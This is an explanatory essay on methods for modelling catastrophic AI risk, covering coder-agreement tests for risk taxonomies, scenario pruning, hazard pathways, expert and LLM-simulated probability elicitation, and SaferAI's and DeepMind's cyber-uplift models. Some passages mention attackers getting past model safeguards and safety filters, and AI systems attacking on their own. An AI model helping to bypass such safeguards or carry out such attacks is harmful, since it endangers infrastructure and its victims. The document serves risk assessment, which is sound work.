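Coders agree more often when they have concrete categories and written rules. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four causes, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. Two of them tested draft rules on a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. A later check gave a kappa of 0.89, but it covered only 31 incidents, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.75 to 1.00).

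A higher agreement score can be weaker evidence. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer agreed with the author on all 20 incidents that both had labelled, giving a kappa of 1.00. The author called this strong evidence that the categories were unambiguous. But two people who agree 90% of the time in the long run still have about a one-in-eight chance of agreeing 20 times in a row. The engineer had also written a work that the paper cites, which the author disclosed.

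Better definitions can raise agreement even on vague subjects. *HarmPot* (2024) asked people to judge how much offline harm a social media post might cause. Agreement was only 0.25 at first, but rose to 0.53 after the researchers merged overlapping categories and clarified the instructions. They then stopped trying to raise it, because they considered the judgment highly subjective, and decided to publish each person's answers separately.

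### Prompting questions or measuring risks

Low agreement matters less if people use the dimensions to prompt questions. A company that asks "who outside our customers could this hurt?" may discover a risk it had missed, whether or not it then labels the risk "externalized". Chin suggests using the dimensions for such open-ended exploration. The six rows cover only 31 of the 192 profiles, even if "variable" means any value, leaving 161 to explore. Some of these are probably impossible or harmless, but the 161 also include the heatwave blackout, in which AI systems misjudge demand and bring down several countries' grids.

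Disagreement between analysts can help identify unclear definitions. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents while developing a list of harms. The researchers calculated agreement for every incident to find unclear definitions, then revised the list. They had not yet tested it on anyone outside their group.

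But people also use dimensions to count incidents and choose policies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that MIT's three causal dimensions are now also used to classify real events in the AI Incident Tracker database. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could respond to risks caused by human decisions with training requirements, and to those caused by AI systems with technical standards. If one coder blames the operator and another the software, their classifications would lead to different policies for the same accident. Chin's table has this problem too, because most values come with their own measures. For these purposes, someone needs to test whether coders agree.

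### What a proper test would involve

A good test of Chin's dimensions would start with a written rulebook that includes examples, borderline cases and separate entries for "any", "irrelevant" and "not enough information". A few coders would try the rulebook on a pilot sample and the researchers would revise it, as the engineers did with their service failures. The test itself would then use new cases.

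The cases should be short descriptions of specific scenarios, not names such as "cyber offence". There should be many more than six, including plenty that involve incompetent systems and plenty that involve second-order effects, because kappa is unstable when a value is rare. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of child-related incidents, suggests a workable scale. It measured agreement on a random 150 of its 1,331 incidents before the coders had discussed their differences.

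The coders should come from outside the team that designed the dimensions, and should include the risk managers and regulators who might use them. They should work alone, without draft labels from a language model. Not everyone has to code every scenario, because Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, can measure agreement when some ratings are missing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it for 16 volunteers who assessed AI evaluation reports in changing pairs, and reported an alpha of 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for another.

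The researchers should publish a separate agreement figure for each dimension, with its margin of error, because in a combined figure near-perfect agreement on intent could hide confusion about reach. They should also ask the same coders to repeat some cases a few weeks later, to check whether each coder's answers stay the same. Finally, they should ask which safety measures each coder would choose. If two coders disagree about the order of an effect but recommend the same measures, their disagreement matters little.

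High agreement would show only that analysts apply the definitions consistently. If the rules required them to mark a deliberately released pathogen as internalized, they could all agree and still overlook most of its victims.

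## How is a pathway from an AI capability to a catastrophe drawn?

An analyst has to choose a scenario before drawing a pathway, because attacks that fit the same description can have different steps. An intentional, linear cyberattack could be an amateur sending fraudulent emails or a state spending months inside a power company's network. After choosing a scenario, the analyst names the hazard, traces the steps to the harm, marks where someone could interrupt them, and decides how much detail is enough.

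### Choosing the scenarios

Dimensions can generate scenarios, but they need to be more specific than Chin's. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe SaferAI's models of attackers who use AI. They built their scenarios from three dimensions: the actor, the target and the vector (the type of attack). They also considered the attacker's intent and the target's defences, but decided these mostly follow from the other three.

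They took the values from existing lists where they could, so that others could repeat the exercise. A scale from the research organisation RAND supplied five levels of attacker, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Government lists of critical infrastructure supplied 16 target sectors, and a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks supplied seven types of attack. In their companion paper on methodology, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations (5 × 16 × 7).

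That is far too many to model in detail. For the cyber models, they merged the sectors into four groups of similar targets. They also redefined some of the attack types, because phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack. Then they cut the combinations down using four principles:

- Historical prevalence: favour attacks that have been common, such as ransomware against companies.
- Realism: drop unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.
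- Expected uplift: keep only scenarios in which AI should noticeably improve the chance of success, the number of attacks, or the attackers' ability to take on better-defended targets.
- Removal of duplicates: drop scenarios that closely resemble others.

Nine scenarios were left:

| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Social engineering and fraudulent business emails |
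| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft and extortion using purchased credentials |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and information-stealing software, to gain access |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
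| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that the models can show whether AI helps the same attackers take on larger, better-defended targets.

The biggest danger of this pruning is that it misses novel attacks, which have no historical prevalence. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues list novelty as a reason to include a scenario. They suggest that AI might overwhelm once-sufficient defences by launching attacks faster and more widely, for example against electrical grids or banks. But novelty isn't one of the four principles in the cyber paper, and all nine scenarios are familiar kinds of attack. None involves an AI system attacking on its own, which Chin considers possible in theory.

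The realism principle can also lead analysts to assume an answer that the risk model should help them find. Amateurs generally can't attack a power grid today, but people use risk models partly to find out whether AI will change that. The paired scenarios test whether skilled attackers can reach harder targets, but not whether less skilled attackers can reach the same ones. Expected uplift has a similar problem, because analysts have to guess where AI will help before they have estimated how much it helps.

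The coverage of targets also has gaps. One of the four groups, transport and emergency services, has no scenario. Dams, nuclear plants, and food and agriculture are on the American government's list of sectors but don't appear in any of the published groups.

Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover only some of the scenarios. A lower bound can still show which safeguards help most, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know that a risk is below some limit. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody has an objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would at least make analysts assign a probability to the scenarios they left out.

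### Naming the hazard

Chin begins each pathway with a hazard and draws the steps that follow as a flowchart. In the cyber flowchart, a developer builds and deploys a model with offensive capabilities, a malicious actor uses it to attack various targets, and the attacks have catastrophic consequences. In the environmental flowchart, demand for AI leads to more energy-intensive data centres, which use carbon-intensive energy and so harm the environment.

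| | Cyber offence | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Energy-intensive data centres |
| Event | An attack | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy |
| Consequence | Damage to infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, international conflict | Environmental harm |
| Upstream measures | Reduce the model's dangerous capabilities | Make training and data centres more efficient |
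| Downstream measures | Strengthen cyber defences, limit the damage | Supply clean energy, remove carbon |

Defenders can detect an attack and stop it, but there is no single moment when the environmental harm can be stopped. Each cut in emissions reduces that harm a little. Chin includes an "event" for it mainly to fit the scheme.

Who needs to act also depends on the hazard. If the hazard is a model's capability, the first measures on the flowchart fall to the model's developer. If it is a data centre, they fall to those who build data centres and supply their power. Testing the model's capabilities doesn't help in that case, because a less capable model can use as much electricity as a more capable one.

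Chin admits that choosing the hazard is partly subjective. An attack on a power grid needs a capable model, an attacker with a motive and a grid with weak defences. Chin chose the capability as the hazard because it can do good as well as harm, and because this fits the tests that AI companies already carry out. An analyst could instead choose the grid's outdated control software. The grid operator would then be responsible for the first measures, and the AI model would appear halfway along the pathway as one of the attacker's tools. Both flowcharts would be accurate, but a regulator who saw only one might regulate only the AI company or only the grid operator.

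Chin's geopolitical pathway shows how much the choice of hazard can affect the measures. Chin names an unstable international environment as the hazard, so the measures mostly concern managing relations between countries and have little to do with AI development. But in the flowchart, an AI race causes the instability. If Chin had named the race as the hazard, AI companies would have been among the first asked to act.

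Chin thinks concentrating on upstream measures is generally right, because whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply should do so. But many of the risks are outside developers' control, so Chin considers upstream measures necessary but not sufficient.

A flowchart also shows each defence only once. In a real attack that lasts for weeks, the defenders block one route and the attackers try another. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could add these reactions to a pathway, but they would have to estimate many more quantities. Alternatively, they could keep the pathways simple and replace them often. Participants in the workshop worried that the field doesn't have the resources to keep up.

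### Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Chin and SaferAI both started from risks that people already discuss. To also find risks that people don't yet discuss, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft (*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). They chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely.

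Their assessors examine an AI system under four headings:

- Capabilities: what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge: what it knows about, such as biochemistry.
- Affordances: the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as unrestricted internet access.
- Impact domains: what it could harm, whether individuals, society or the natural world.

Each heading divides into narrower "aspects", and each aspect into individual hazards. The listed hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add their own.

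For each aspect, the assessors ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Suppose a system plans well and knows a lot about industrial control systems but has no internet access. By imagining it with full access, the assessors see that the lack of access may be all that prevents an attack, so the company should be very careful about granting it.

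The assessors also consider harms from a system's competence, its incompetence, and the two together. For example, a system that plans brilliantly but doesn't understand side effects could carry out an unsafe plan very efficiently. In more thorough assessments, they examine how pairs of aspects interact. The number of larger combinations soon becomes unmanageable (50 aspects would form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three), so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend choosing which of these to examine by working from known and imagined threats.

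This search can help assessors find risks that they would miss using SaferAI's dimensions. For example, nobody attacks anything in the heatwave blackout, so no combination of actor, target and vector would generate that scenario. An assessor might well think of it by asking how an incompetent system could harm infrastructure.

The drawback is the amount of work this takes. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment needs substantial resources, and that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples they are given and overlook more unusual risks. They offer eleven versions of the procedure, from shallow to deep, for organisations with different amounts of time and expertise.

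### Tracing the steps in both directions

A pathway in this framework has six kinds of element. Wisakanto and colleagues give several examples of each, and some of them fit together into a version of the power grid attack:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | Coding knowledge |
| Hazard close to the source | Bypass of security controls |
| Intermediate step | Unauthorised commands to industrial control systems |
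| Propagation operator | Adversarial exploitation |
| Hazard close to the harm | Critical failure of the power grid |
| Terminal aspect | Society's infrastructure and institutions |

Assessors can trace the pathway forwards, starting from the system's coding knowledge and asking what could happen next, as in an event tree. They can also start from the blackout and work backwards to what could have caused it, as in a fault tree. Forward tracing can reveal harms that nobody had considered. Backward tracing keeps the analysis tied to real harms and can reveal causes that forward tracing missed. For example, the forward pathways to a blackout might all involve attackers, while working backwards shows that a bad forecast of demand would be enough to cause one.

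Propagation operators describe how a risk changes as it spreads. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses, which they call skew. The small harms add up as doctors use the system on more patients (accrual). Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group of patients is at a disadvantage at each one (correlation). Doctors then adapt their practices to the systems (entrainment), and the result is a public health problem.

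Assessors can also create a new pathway by applying an operator to an existing one. For instance, adding correlation to the grid attack suggests a scenario in which many electricity companies use the same flawed software and fail at the same time.

The operators label these mechanisms but don't measure them. For most of the steps that involve society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely on structured expert judgement supported by evidence such as historical parallels. For the most uncertain steps, assessors may only be able to describe the causal link in words.

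### From pathways to a report card

The assessors then rate how severe each scenario would be and how likely it is. Severity has six levels, which also have criteria for unemployment, environmental damage and other harms:

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
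| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The death tolls are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Each level therefore covers a wider range than the one below it, from a factor of 20 at level 1 to a factor of more than 140 at level 5.

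These levels are coarse for catastrophic risks, since a disaster that kills four million people and one that kills 400 million both belong to level 5. Chin's threshold for a catastrophe is near the bottom of that level, and California's much lower threshold is in level 2.

Some of the published figures look like mistakes. Damage at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 works out at $10 million per death, which suggests that level 4 should start at $400 billion rather than the published $40 billion. Level 5 also requires only 15,000 people to be out of work for a year, compared with 12 million at level 4.

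Likelihood has nine levels. The highest is for events with a probability of at least one in ten, and the lowest is for odds longer than one in a trillion. The probability refers to a fixed period, such as one year or five. To estimate it, assessors break the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified example, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

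Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1 gives 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the true probability of misuse were half as high, the result would be one in 4,000, which is still between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Broad bands make such errors matter less and avoid suggesting more precision than anyone can justify. Test results can serve as evidence for individual steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors can use that figure to help estimate the probability that an attacker would do the same.

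A spreadsheet converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card then shows the highest level in each group of aspects and the highest level overall. It also sorts the scenarios by whether they could contribute to a social, economic, political or environmental breakdown, or to one in public health or critical infrastructure. When members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates and use the highest remaining estimate.

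Taking the highest level keeps harmless scenarios from diluting a dangerous one, as they would in an average. But the highest level doesn't reflect how many dangerous scenarios there are. If a system had 100 independent ways to kill a million people, each with a probability of one in 5,000, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 2%, but the report card would give the same level as if there were only one way. A separate matrix counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the difference. Searching harder can raise the highest level but can't lower it, so a thorough company may look more dangerous than a careless one.

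Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, and leave future studies to examine how consistent different assessors are. When they published the framework, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. Experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks down complex scenarios and records uncertainty, but wanted exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgement beforehand.

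### How much detail is enough?

Cybersecurity analysts often use attack trees, which show the different series of steps an attacker could take. Murray and colleagues decided against using them for SaferAI's nine scenarios for three reasons. One specific network would have had to represent every company of its type, there is little data at that level of detail, and experts might have had to make an impossible number of estimates.

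One way to draw the pathway for a cyberattack is to use MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework that divides attacks into 14 tactics. Each tactic is an objective, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and can be achieved with several techniques. The pathway includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, so the attacker has to succeed at every step. Experts estimate one probability of success for each tactic, even if the attacker uses it several times. This keeps the number of questions manageable but leaves out partial success.

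Smaller steps are easier to estimate. An expert asked whether a state could break into a grid operator's network has to consider many things at once, while a question about a single technique is more self-contained. Murray and colleagues add that detailed models show which steps are bottlenecks, and so where a safeguard would help most. Detailed models are also easier to connect to AI benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills.

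But detail can make the total less accurate. Suppose an expert who knows the history of such attacks gives the state a 0.3 chance of getting in. An analyst splits the question into two independent routes with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.1. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.85 × 0.9), or about 0.24. The rest of the expert's 0.3 may have come from routes the analyst left out, including some the expert couldn't have named. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate the individual steps, so that the combined figure doesn't match any attack that could happen.

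More steps also mean more connections between them. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten quantities have 45. Participants in their workshop doubted that the available data could justify very detailed models, and thought such models might give a false sense of accuracy.

SaferAI's rules for splitting a step try to balance these considerations. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part and the parts cover all the ways AI could help. They avoid:

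- steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path
- steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary
- steps that could fail only for reasons already counted elsewhere
- splits that would add more error than an overall estimate, typically when there is data on how often attackers succeed but not on how they do it

The rule about unnecessary steps matters because every extra step lowers the calculated probability of the whole attack. Five steps with a 0.8 chance each give about 0.33, and adding two optional steps, also at 0.8, would wrongly reduce that to 0.21.

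In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues split a tactic into techniques when AI helps with some techniques more than others, and they include only the essential techniques. They leave a tactic whole if it almost always succeeds, since splitting it would barely change the result, or if nobody really knows how the attacker would proceed.

Analysts then decide how the techniques combine. They use AND if the attacker needs all of them, OR if any one will do and the attacker can try them all, and CHOICE if any one will do but the attacker can try only one. For example, suppose a grid operator's systems have two independent ways in, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. An attacker who can try both gets in with a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.45 for an attacker who can try only one and picks each route half the time.

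The rules can conflict, especially for states. One reason to split a state's tactic is that AI might help with some techniques far more than others, but outsiders often don't know which techniques the state would use, which favors leaving the tactic whole. Murray and colleagues usually leave it whole for OC4 and OC5 attackers, so the attackers most capable of causing a catastrophe tend to have the least detailed pathways.

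## How are numbers put on a pathway?

The probabilities on a pathway's steps give the chance that one attack succeeds. To estimate the harm over a year, an analyst also needs the number of attacks and the damage from each success. In the method that SaferAI published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues combine these quantities, first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with it.

### The risk equation

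Murray and colleagues multiply four factors for each scenario:

annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

For cyberattacks, the result is the expected damage in US dollars. Attacks can also injure or kill people, but the team used money as a common unit for simplicity. They counted attackers and attempts separately because AI could both increase the number of attackers and let each one work faster.

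Suppose, to invent an example, that 100 criminal groups each attack two companies a year without AI. One attempt in 20 succeeds and costs the victim $1 million, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. AI then increases all four factors:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 30% |
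| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 13% |
| Expected annual damage | $10 million | $38.9 million | 3.9 | 100%, before rounding |

No factor even doubles, but the damage almost quadruples because the increases multiply.

The last column is hard to work out because the apparent effect of a change depends on when it comes in the sequence. If the probability of success rises first, the damage goes from $10 million to $18 million, an increase of $8 million. If it rises last, the damage goes from $21.6 million to $38.9 million, an increase of $17.3 million, or about twice as much.

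A Shapley value solves this problem by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues calculate it with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The rise in the probability of success then contributes ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whatever the order. The logarithms of the four ratios add up to about 1.36, and 0.59 is 43% of that.

They also report two simpler ratios. "Volume uplift" is the factor by which the number of attacks increases, and "efficacy uplift" is the factor by which an attack's probability of success increases. Both are 1.8 in the example.

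### Estimating the baseline

The baseline is the risk when attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to help them. Murray and colleagues took most of their figures from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. Their sources include security companies, government agencies, police forces and the specialist press. An outside expert then reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

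The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks. In the model of ransomware against small companies, for example, one necessary step is running the attackers' code on the victim's systems. The team's best estimate for this step was 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%, and it warned that the source material was weak. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would multiply the expected damage by 4.5, more than AI does in the invented example.

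Some of this error cancels out when analysts compare the risk with and without AI, because it affects both figures. The baseline also limits how much AI can help attackers. AI can multiply their chances of success at a step by at most about 1.1 if they already succeed 90% of the time, but by up to 5 if they succeed 20% of the time.

### From test scores to risk

Hardly anyone has measured how AI changes these factors in real crime. SaferAI therefore uses key risk indicators, measurements that give indirect evidence about the factors. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks that anyone can run cheaply on a new model. They also considered experts' attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, trials comparing people with and without AI, and reports of real incidents. They judged the first two expensive and soon out of date, and thought there were too few incident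 reports.

They looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from security competitions and rates their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Most of the others relied on multiple-choice questions, which they considered unrealistic, or on another AI model to grade the answers.

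For each factor, the researchers picked one of the two benchmarks and five of its tasks, ranging from easy to hard. They then asked experts what the factor's value would be if a given task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could solve more than nine times out of ten. The answers link test scores to risk, so a company could test a new model and get a new estimate without consulting the experts again.

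The weak point is the link itself, which is a matter of judgement. There are no data on how many more criminals would attack companies if AI could solve a particular puzzle. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), although several of the attacks depend on it, so for those steps the experts had to assume that an AI system that is good at hacking is probably also good at deceiving people.

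### Asking the experts

SaferAI collected the estimates with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of Delphi study. Each expert first studied the model alone and made estimates with written reasons. The experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop, where experienced forecasters questioned their reasoning. Afterwards they made a second set of estimates in private, without having to agree with the group or change their minds. The team then combined these second estimates.

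For every estimate, the experts answered four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Putting numbers on a pathway takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to estimate that scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which meant making 50 estimates, twice. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

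### Combining the estimates

The team next turns each expert's answers into a distribution, a curve showing how likely the expert thinks each value is. For probabilities they use beta distributions, which always stay between 0 and 1. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they use PERT distributions, which have a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. The mean is:

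μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert is certain that there will be between 50 and 400 attackers, and thinks 120 most likely, the mean is (50 + 4 × 120 + 400) / 6 = 155. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above 120 than below it. If the expert is only 80% confident in the range, the distribution is wider.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the annual damage. The results of many runs form a distribution for the total. Using one expert per run keeps together estimates based on the same assumptions. For example, an expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to make them much more successful.

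Within each draw, the steps of the attack combine through the AND, OR and CHOICE gates. For steps that are all necessary, the formula is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here *s* is success at a step and *B* is the AI's benchmark score. Each probability after the first is conditional on success at the previous step.

### What the nine cyber models found

The human experts covered only one scenario, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight. It instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented specialists, including a "red team operator", who attacks companies' systems with their permission to find weaknesses. A human expert checked the resulting estimates for implausible values.

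In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher than the baseline when attackers could use the best AI available in October 2025. The increase was largest for amateurs sending fraudulent emails, but that result needs particular caution because these attacks depend heavily on social engineering, which neither benchmark tests. Expected damage generally rose much further if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks.

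No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. The simulated experts' reasons included a lack of infrastructure and a greater risk of being caught. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

The paired scenarios did not clearly show whether AI helps attackers take on larger targets. For ransomware, the number of attackers rose for small companies but barely changed for large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones, especially with more capable AI, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

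The two scenarios in which AI reduced the expected damage were espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts suggested that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. This is possible, but their answers may partly repeat the instructions, because the prompt published with the method tells the language model to account for AI errors and the time people spend fixing them.

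Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could range from $1 million to $15 million. By the PERT formula, its mean is $4 million. If a simulated expert then gives a best guess of $2.2 million and a range from $1.5 million to $3.5 million, the mean falls to $2.3 million. The calculation would show a large reduction in risk, although the expert's best guess was that AI would make a typical attack slightly worse.

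Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the results may still help people compare scenarios and set priorities. Comparisons also need care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, whose errors may differ between scenarios.

### Human and simulated experts

The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario that the human experts had covered, so SaferAI could compare the two sets of estimates. The probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

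The gap in the total was even wider. Human experts expected a much larger increase in risk from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. Smaller gaps in the individual estimates can easily multiply to this size. If one expert's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% below another's, their totals differ by a factor of 11 even if they agree on the probability of success.

The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did, perhaps because all five simulated experts were the same language model. They also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated estimates may have depended more on a task's relevance than on its difficulty, or that SaferAI's ranking of difficulty was wrong.

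The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some evidently adjusted their confidence much better than others. None of this shows whether the humans or the language model were more accurate, because nobody knows the true values.

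### Steps that succeed or fail together

A pathway's overall probability depends heavily on how its steps are related. An attack that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

Real attacks are probably somewhere in between. For example, suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.8, while the other half succeed with probability 0.2. The average for each step is still 0.5, but about 16% of attacks get through all five steps, almost all of them by skilled attackers.

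SaferAI's formula partly deals with this by using the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. If an attack ends at the first failure, anyone who reaches the fourth step has already completed the first three, so multiplying the probabilities is correct. In the example, the probabilities should rise from step to step as the unskilled attackers drop out.

At each step, the experts need to consider only the attackers who completed the earlier steps. An expert who thinks about a typical attacker instead will answer 0.5 each time and get 3% overall rather than 16%. Historical data can cause the same mistake if they cover all attackers instead of those who got that far.

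Murray and colleagues reply that the benchmark score also accounts for some of the dependence, since a better AI model can help with several steps at once. They acknowledge that they left out other links to keep the calculations manageable, such as that a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. If the improved odds in the invented example attracted 150 groups instead of 120, the annual damage would be $48.6 million instead of $38.9 million.

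### Missing routes and missing defences

Bayesian networks can include a "leak", the probability that the outcome happens by a route not in the model. SaferAI sets it to zero. Murray and colleagues say they did this to keep the first version simple and don't claim to have included every route.

A leak matters most for unlikely events. Suppose the leak is a 2% chance that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has thought of. If the known routes give a 50% chance of success, adding the leak raises it only to 51%. If they give a 0.1% chance, the leak raises it to about 2.1%, which is about 21 times as high. Analysts who calculate a very small probability of catastrophe may therefore have shown only that the routes they know about are unlikely.

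Whole scenarios can also be missing, since SaferAI favoured familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues argue that novel attacks, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars, are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for a one-year forecast, but less so the further ahead a government wants to look.

Other omissions make the estimates too high. The estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they get around a company's safeguards or because they use a model that anyone can download and modify. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get this access. If that probability were 30% and multiplied only the extra damage from AI, the annual damage in the invented example would fall from $38.9 million to about $18.7 million.

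The models also leave out new defences, including those that use AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. They add that others could extend the models to include defence.

### Rare but enormous losses

Some kinds of damage have a "fat tail", meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million. An expert who thinks only about ordinary attacks might estimate the average at $1 million and miss more than nine-tenths of the expected damage.

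SaferAI's ranges describe how unsure an expert is about the average, not how much individual attacks vary, so they don't solve this problem. The expert is supposed to include extreme losses in the average, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to do intuitively. They say their method probably underestimates the risk when tails are fat, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

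The distinction also affects what the results mean. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to support claims such as "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". This is different from a 90% chance that the damage in a given year will exceed $1 billion. If a $110 billion disaster happens once a century on average, the expected annual damage is $1.1 billion, but 99 years out of 100 have no such damage. For catastrophes, a government would also want to know the probability of the disaster, as Kaplan and Garrick argued.

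### Estimating costs instead

Another way to measure AI's effect is to estimate how much it reduces the resources needed for an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that some stages of an attack need so much time, money or expertise that only well-resourced groups can manage them. If AI greatly reduces these requirements, many more people could carry out serious attacks.

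Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. They compare this to measuring inflation, where economists track the price of a basket of typical goods. They chose the basket's seven types of attack, which SaferAI later reused, after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

They divide each attack into seven stages and use expert estimates and data on past breaches to find the bottlenecks, which are the stages hardest for attackers. Murray and colleagues define a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 for one stage and $5,000 for another. If AI halves the cost of the $60,000 stage, the total falls to $70,000, whereas halving the cost of the $5,000 stage only lowers it to $97,500.

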